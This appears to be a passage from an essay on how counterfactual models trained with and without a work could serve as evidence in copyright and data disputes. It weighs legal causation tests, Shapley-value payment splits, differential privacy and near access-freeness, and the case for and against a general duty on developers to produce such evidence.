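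Comparing a published text with unpublished drafts can mislead an auditor, because publication changes the rest of the web. Suppose J.K. Rowling had chosen at random between the names Harry Potter and Leo Osborne for her hero. A model trained on none of her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the name would appear in its training data through reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction. Its lower loss on the published version would then wrongly suggest that the developer had used the books.

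They recommend three kinds of evidence instead. The first is a random string planted in a text before publication, perhaps hidden in a web page's code. If the publisher picks the string from 1,000 equally likely ones, and the model later ranks it among the ten most probable, the false-positive rate is at most 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%. This works because nobody else has a reason to repeat a meaningless string, so a model that never saw the page is no more likely to rank that string highly than any of the others. The second is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, which can be detectable even when only 5% of the training text has it. The third is a long, distinctive passage that the model reproduces from a short prompt.

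Later work weakens the case for relying on reproduced passages. Liu and colleagues found that a model can learn a passage from near-copies even after researchers remove every exact copy. A long quotation from *Bunny* would therefore be good evidence that the model learned from the novel's words, but not that the developer used any particular copy. Planted strings avoid this problem, but they have to be in place before the developer collects the text, so they can't help with a novel already published without them. The developer's cleaning software might also remove them.

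All three show at most that the developer used the work. A model can memorise a random string without getting better at writing novels. This evidence is therefore most useful for starting a case when the developer denies using the work or refuses to say.

If a court obtained several counterfactual models, the original objection to membership inference would largely disappear, because the auditor could run the test on those models and count its false alarms. But the auditor could then also measure the effect directly.

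### What each level of access allows

Donaghy and colleagues classify models as closed, open-weight, open-source or fully auditable. The table adds a level for auditors who get the data but not the full training procedure, and lists the best comparison available at each level.

| What the auditor has | Examples | Best available comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Claude Opus, Gemini | A planted string against strings that nobody published |
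| Weights | Qwen, DeepSeek | The model before and after fine-tuning that the auditor does |
| Weights and data | A closed model under a court order | Small models trained with and without the removal set |
| Weights, data and training procedure | OLMo, Pythia | Full-size models trained with and without it, which gives an average effect |
| All of these, with exactly repeatable training | OPEN-1B | The same run with and without it, which gives the effect on that model |

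An auditor who has the model's weights but not its training data can measure the model's loss on any text and compute the gradient of a known document, but can't search for near-copies or train a version of the model without them. The data is more useful than the weights because an auditor could use it to find the copies and run small experiments, even without the company's exact training procedure. Those experiments would still have the weaknesses of small models described earlier.

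The last two levels also require computing power. Even if a court ordered a company to hand over everything, the claimants would still have to pay for the retraining. The EU's AI Act doesn't expressly give regulators the means to retrain a model.

The company will therefore usually have to do the training itself. The auditor can still control the most important parts: choosing the removal set and the measures, holding hashes of the data, testing the checkpoints on the removed text, and repeating stretches of the run on separate computers.

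## From a measured effect to a finding of responsibility

Suppose OpenAI trains a model without *Bunny*, the auditor's checks find nothing wrong, and the new model clearly differs from the original. The auditor has then established that the novel had an effect. A court still has to decide whether anyone is responsible for that effect, which depends partly on what the law counts as a cause.

### The but-for test

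British and American courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act, a question much like the auditor's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant test for what lawyers call cause in fact. The act must also be a "proximate" cause, a vaguer requirement that excludes results too remote or freakish.

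A counterfactual model can give better evidence on the but-for question than courts usually get, because a developer can repeat a training run. In the encyclopedia's example, a sailor falls overboard and drowns after someone has destroyed the boat's life preserver. Nobody can know whether a crewmate would have thrown it in time or whether the sailor would have reached it, and nobody can repeat the accident to find out.

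The court also has to decide what to imagine in place of the defendant's act. Sometimes it changes only what made the act wrongful. If a developer's only wrong was to download a novel from a pirate site instead of buying it, the counterfactual model would train on a bought copy and come out the same. The piracy would then have had no effect on the model, even if training on the novel had a large one.

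When a result depends on chance, some courts ask whether the act made the harm more likely. This test can be applied to results averaged over training runs with different random seeds. If 30% of models trained with a document recite a passage and 20% of those trained without it do, the document raised the chance by 10 percentage points, even if nobody can tell what the released model would have done without it.

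The but-for test fails when several causes are each enough to produce the harm. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither fire was necessary. The test therefore implies that neither caused the damage, a conclusion courts consistently reject.

Training data can produce the same problem, as in the earlier example of 100 websites that each carry a near-identical passage from *Bunny*. Suppose the model needs 16 copies to learn to recite the passage. It would still recite it if any one copy were removed, so no website passes the but-for test. This hardly matters if Awad sues OpenAI, because the act in question is training on all 100 copies and the auditor can remove them all. It matters more if she sues one of the websites, or if their owners each want part of a licence fee.

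Here no copy is even sufficient by itself. *The law of causation* describes a similar example from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, in which twenty people push a bus over a cliff when thirteen could have done it.

The UK Supreme Court faced a much larger case of this kind after the first Covid-19 lockdown. Many businesses were insured against losses from a disease occurring within 25 miles of their premises. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed the same national restrictions even if one such area had been free of Covid, so the local cases had caused no loss. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance UK Ltd* (Hamblen and Leggatt, 2021), the judges accepted that the government probably would have acted the same way. But they agreed with the lower court that every case in the country was an equal cause of the restrictions. The insurers lost, and the law firm Slaughter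 and May (2021), which had advised one of them, wrote that the judgment developed the law on concurrent causes. The court was interpreting insurance contracts, so its ruling doesn't settle how judges should treat training data.

### Other tests for the 100 copies

In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces the idea to earlier work by H.L.A. Hart, Tony Honoré and J.L. Mackie. Any 16 of the 100 copies are enough for the model to recite the passage, and 15 are not, so each website's copy is a necessary element of some sufficient set and counts as a cause. An auditor could support this finding by training models with different numbers of copies, but not by removing one copy from the full dataset.

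The order of training complicates the result. If one fire destroys a house before a second arrives, only the first is a cause. Similarly, the model might have learned the passage from the first 16 copies, in which case the other 84 added nothing. But Wei and colleagues found that models can forget passages they saw only early in training, so the later copies may have prevented the model from forgetting this one. Checkpoints could help settle this. NESS also counts both a website with one copy and a website with 40 as causes, but it doesn't indicate how much each should pay.

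Some American courts ask instead whether an act was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The first two Restatements of Torts, influential summaries of American law, adopted this test mainly to handle cases like the two fires. It gives little guidance about the 100 copies, because they all contributed equally and a judge could reasonably call every copy substantial or none of them. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, cites the legal scholar Dan Dobbs's remark that the test is "not so much a test as an incantation". Weigand also worries that courts will use it to hold people liable for acts that were neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm, which is the position of each website.

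Market-share liability divides damages among manufacturers without identifying which one caused a particular injury. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980)* describes how it began in California, where women sued the makers of DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The women couldn't identify which company had made the drug their mothers took, so the court made each company responsible in proportion to its market share. *California Expands Tort Liability Under the Novel "Market Share" Theory* describes this as removing the causation requirement.

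If each website has one copy, each would pay 1%. But the women lacked information, whereas an auditor with good records knows that the developer used every copy. The rule fits better if the developer used only some of the websites and kept no record of which. It might also fit an author who finds AI-written imitations of her novels on sale and can't tell whose model wrote them. New York's highest court went further than California's and let women collect even from companies that could prove they were not involved (Page, 2020, *Diethylstilbestrol and the Birth of Market-Share Liability*). Under a rule like that, a developer could not use a counterfactual model showing no effect as a defence.

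The US Supreme Court took a more cautious approach in a case about restitution for a woman after images of her childhood abuse had circulated among many people. The victims' rights group NCVLI (2014) reports that the court held it was wrong to apply the traditional but-for test to one man who possessed some of the images. But according to SCOTUSblog's *Paroline v. United States*, he owed restitution only for the consequences of his own conduct. By analogy, a website could owe something for its copy without owing for all 100 copies, though a court would still need a way to set the amount.

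### Dividing an effect with Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, give a definite way to divide an effect. Imagine adding the contributors to the training data one at a time and recording how much each one changes the result. A contributor's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order. With two contributors, A and B, and v standing for the model's benchmark score:

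value of A = ½ × (v(A alone) − v(neither)) + ½ × (v(both) − v(B alone))

Suppose the model scores 50 with neither publisher's books, 56 with only A's, 54 with only B's and 58 with both.

| Publisher | Gain if added first | Gain if added second | Shapley value | Loss if removed from the full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The Shapley values add up to 8 points, the whole gain from the two publishers. The leave-one-out losses add up to only 6, which leaves two points unattributed. Each of the 100 identical copies has a Shapley value of 1% of the effect, but a leave-one-out effect of zero.

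*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) proposes paying copyright owners in proportion to their Shapley values. An artist would earn more from a generated picture if adding the artist's work to many combinations of other artists' work made the picture more likely. *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (2024) would also divide profits between artists and the developer.

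An exact calculation requires a model for every combination of contributors. With two publishers, that means four models, one of which the developer already has. At the earlier estimate of $9 million per run, training the other three would cost $27 million. With eight sources, the number rises to 256 models, and with the 194 works in the authors' lawsuit, to about 2.5 × 10⁵⁸. An analyst can estimate the values from a random sample of combinations, but the estimates will then contain sampling error as well as training noise.

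Even exact values would be a doubtful basis for payment, because contributors could manipulate them. Suppose A and B have identical catalogues, and including one or both raises the score by 8 points, so each has a value of 4. If A submits its catalogue again under another name, the 8 points are split three ways, at 2.67 each, and A collects 5.33. An auditor would have to merge duplicates before calculating the values, and then decide which owner should be paid for them.

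The values also depend on combinations of training data that nobody would have used. A publisher's payment could depend on how its books would affect a model trained on no other books, even though no company would sell such a model. The values depend on the behaviour measure too. Some contributors may have negative values because their data made the model worse, but few people would conclude that they owe the developer money.

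Shapley values are even less suitable as a measure of blame. A website that lawfully quotes a passage and a pirate site that copies it can have the same value, because the calculation leaves out how each one behaved. It also divides the whole effect among the contributors, even if all of them acted reasonably.

### How close is close enough?

A developer could try to guarantee that no work has much effect, instead of measuring the effect of each one. Differential privacy does this by limiting how much any one item can change the training process, usually by adding noise. It sets the same kind of limit as the earlier definition of unlearning, but compares training with an item to training without it. Adding the item can multiply the probability of any behaviour by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ.

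If ε is 1 and δ is 0, and a model trained without an item would recite a passage with a probability of one in a million, training on the item can raise that probability to at most about 2.7 in a million.

This limit applies to single items. If the training data contains 16 copies of a passage, the factor e^ε becomes e^(16ε), or about 9 million when ε = 1, which is too large to usefully limit the chance that the model will recite the passage. The developer has to find near-copies first, as in an ordinary audit.

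Near access-freeness limits only the model's outputs. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare the model with a "safe" one trained without access to a work. In its strictest form, their standard requires this for every prompt x and output y:

p(y given x) ≤ 2^k × safe(y given x)

Here k is the permitted difference in bits. If k is 10 and the safe model would write something close to *Bunny* with a probability of one in a trillion, the released model's probability can be up to about one in a billion. A model that stored every book in its weights would violate differential privacy, but it could be near access-free if it never produced the text.

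Training a safe model for each work would take a lot of compute, so Vyas and colleagues split the data in two and train a model on each half. If each work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for it. For each output, they take the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scale the results so they add up to 1. Text that only one model has memorised usually becomes unlikely.

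Aloni Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that this method can still permit word-for-word copying. Suppose the first model always answers a description of a novel's ideas with the novel itself, while the second would produce that text with probability one in a billion. The first model gives every other answer probability zero, so the lower of the two probabilities is zero for everything except the novel, and scaling raises the novel's probability from one in a billion to 1. The method's formal guarantee still holds, but for that prompt it allows a difference of about 30 bits, or a factor of a billion.

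Fixing a small k for every prompt doesn't solve the problem, because a user can ask many questions. Cohen describes a model that answers certain prompts with what looks like a coin toss, slightly biased towards the next digit of the stored training data. If k is 0.1, the correct digit can come up 53.6% of the time. A user who repeats each question often enough and takes the majority answer can recover the whole dataset.

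Nobody would build these models by accident, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may be useful in practice. But he reviews an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator protected by a similar method. Repeating a prompt and keeping the closest match raised the rate of infringing images from 0.40% to 13.64%, or from 8.52% to 77.36% with specially written prompts. Their version of the protection differed somewhat from the original, so the attack is strong but not conclusive evidence against the original.

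Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, whom Cohen quotes, point out that a copier can't escape liability by showing that it would otherwise have copied the same work from somewhere else. This supports Bogen and colleagues' objection to using a counterfactual model to excuse copying.

Cohen's alternative takes its name from clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description without seeing the original. It compares what a user produces using the real model to what the same user would produce using a model trained without the work or anything derived from it. If the user would rarely copy the work using the second model, the standard requires that they also rarely copy it using the real one. The standard covers any number of prompts and protects careful users, but it does not guarantee that nobody can make the model copy.

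He proves that differentially private training meets the standard if no more than one item in the dataset derives from any copyrighted work. If β is the user's chance of copying in the clean room and the data draws on N copyrighted works, the chance of copying with the real model is at most:

(e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

With ε at 5, N at 10,000, β at one in a billion and δ at zero, the limit is about 0.15%. If β is one in a million instead, the limit exceeds 100% and so gives no protection. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve either value of β, but nobody can check. He also calls it "hopeless" to build a clean enough dataset for pretraining, though building one with tens of thousands of items for fine-tuning seems feasible.

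He suggests a much simpler rule, under which the developer would cover the user's liability if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts could check this by searching the data, without training a counterfactual model.

### Which claims need a counterfactual model

Many disputes about training data need less than a full comparison.

| Claim | Comparison needed | Cheapest adequate method | Would records or output tests do instead? |
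|---|---|---|---|
| An output copies a work | The output and the work | Compare the texts and search the training data | Usually yes |
| A source raised the product's value | Models trained with and without the source, on a measure linked to sales or use | The developer's past experiments, or several pairs of small models | No |
| The developer honoured a deletion request | The current model and one retrained without the data | Check the data and repeat parts of the run if the developer retrained; retrain for a sample of requests if it edited the model | Records may do if the developer retrained; output tests alone won't |
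| A dataset produced a dangerous ability | Models trained with and without the dataset, large enough to have the ability | Medium-sized models trained on filtered and unfiltered data | No, though output tests can show that the ability exists |
| Leaked questions inflated a test score | The model's score and the score of one that never saw the questions | Test the existing model on similar questions that didn't leak | Usually yes, if there are enough similar questions |

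The most direct evidence of copying is the model's output. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that extracting a text from a model is an observable consequence of memorisation. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025) reports that in November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics, finding that both the training and the output infringed copyright. A counterfactual model is more useful for a claim about value, where the output may not resemble the source.

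Records and outputs work well together when a test has leaked. Suppose 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions leaked, and a model gets 90% of those right but 70% of the others. Its overall score is 74%, about four points too high if the leaked questions were no easier than the rest. Wei and colleagues found that seeing a leaked question mostly didn't help with others from the same benchmark, which supports using the score on the unleaked questions to estimate what the model would have scored without the leak.

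The evidence a regulator needs about a dangerous ability depends on the decision. A regulator can test the released model to decide whether it is too dangerous to sell. But to decide whether developers should filter certain texts out of the training data, the regulator needs to know whether filtering works, which requires comparing models trained with and without those texts, as *Deep Ignorance* does.

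### The case for a general duty

The best argument for requiring developers to produce counterfactual evidence is that usually nobody else can. Without that requirement, a developer can claim that a book made no difference, decline to test the claim, and win because the author has no evidence against it. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost partly because they had little evidence of market harm.

A duty would also be much cheaper to meet if developers knew about it before training. They could keep checkpoints, leave out a random selection of books, and train one set of small models for many claimants to use, rather than repeat the work for each lawsuit.

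Other evidence may also become harder to find as developers train new models on text from older ones. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) warns that this can spread an author's expression through successive datasets until the usual proof of access and similarity is no longer feasible. A counterfactual comparison could still detect the author's influence, but the developer might also have to retrain the older models and regenerate their text.

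### The case against

The most obvious objection to retraining is its cost. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* counts more than 100 pending copyright lawsuits over generative AI. One $9 million retraining run per lawsuit would cost more than $900 million in total, and a single run can't separate a small effect from noise. In many of these cases, the judge could decide the main issues without the retraining results.

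Requiring a second training run would burden small developers most. A large company can afford one, but a start-up that has spent most of its money on the first run may not be able to. A hospital that fine-tunes another company's model couldn't repeat the pretraining, because it doesn't have the data. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, but then people harmed by their models would have no right to the evidence.

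A general duty could also weaken rules that don't require proof of effect. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models simply because the models were built with improperly obtained data. If counterfactual evidence became routine, companies might argue that deletion is unfair unless the data measurably changed the model.

The most serious objection is that the evidence could give developers a defence against almost everyone. In the earlier example of 10,000 books that each help very slightly, every author's claim would fail if judged separately, even though the books together make a large difference. The duty would then produce thousands of expensive reports showing that no single contributor mattered.

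In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, Liang and Lu (2026) show when this defence would become stronger over time. They propose that an output infringes on a work if the model could not have generated it without training on that work. In one of their simplest examples, works are numbers, and a model can generate any number between those it was trained on. A model trained on 2, 4, 6 and 20 can produce any number from 2 to 20. Without the 20 it can't go above 6, so an output of 12 infringes on the 20. Removing the 4 changes nothing, because the model can still produce any number from 2 to 20.

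Liang and Lu prove that, if highly original works are rare enough, the share of possible outputs that depend on any single work shrinks towards zero as the collection grows. If breakthroughs keep appearing, some outputs may always depend on one work. They suggest that literary fiction may be closer to the second case and genre fiction to the first, so the author of an unusual novel might keep a claim that most romance writers would lose. Real language models, unlike the one in the proof, give almost any text some probability, so a court would still need to decide how much less likely an output has to become when the work is left out of training.

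The same example model shows why authors may do better together. Without the 2, it can't produce anything below 4, and the 4 supports no claim by itself. But without both, it can't produce anything below 6, so the joint claim is larger than the separate claims combined. Liang and Lu conclude that a group licence may be worth more than the sum of individual ones.

Courts therefore don't have to accept the defence that no single contributor matters. They can consider the combined effect of all the books a developer used without permission, much as the UK Supreme Court considered all the Covid cases in the country together. That would make an effect easier to detect and let many authors share the cost of measuring it. The court would still have to decide how to divide any payment among them, which it couldn't do from the experiment alone.
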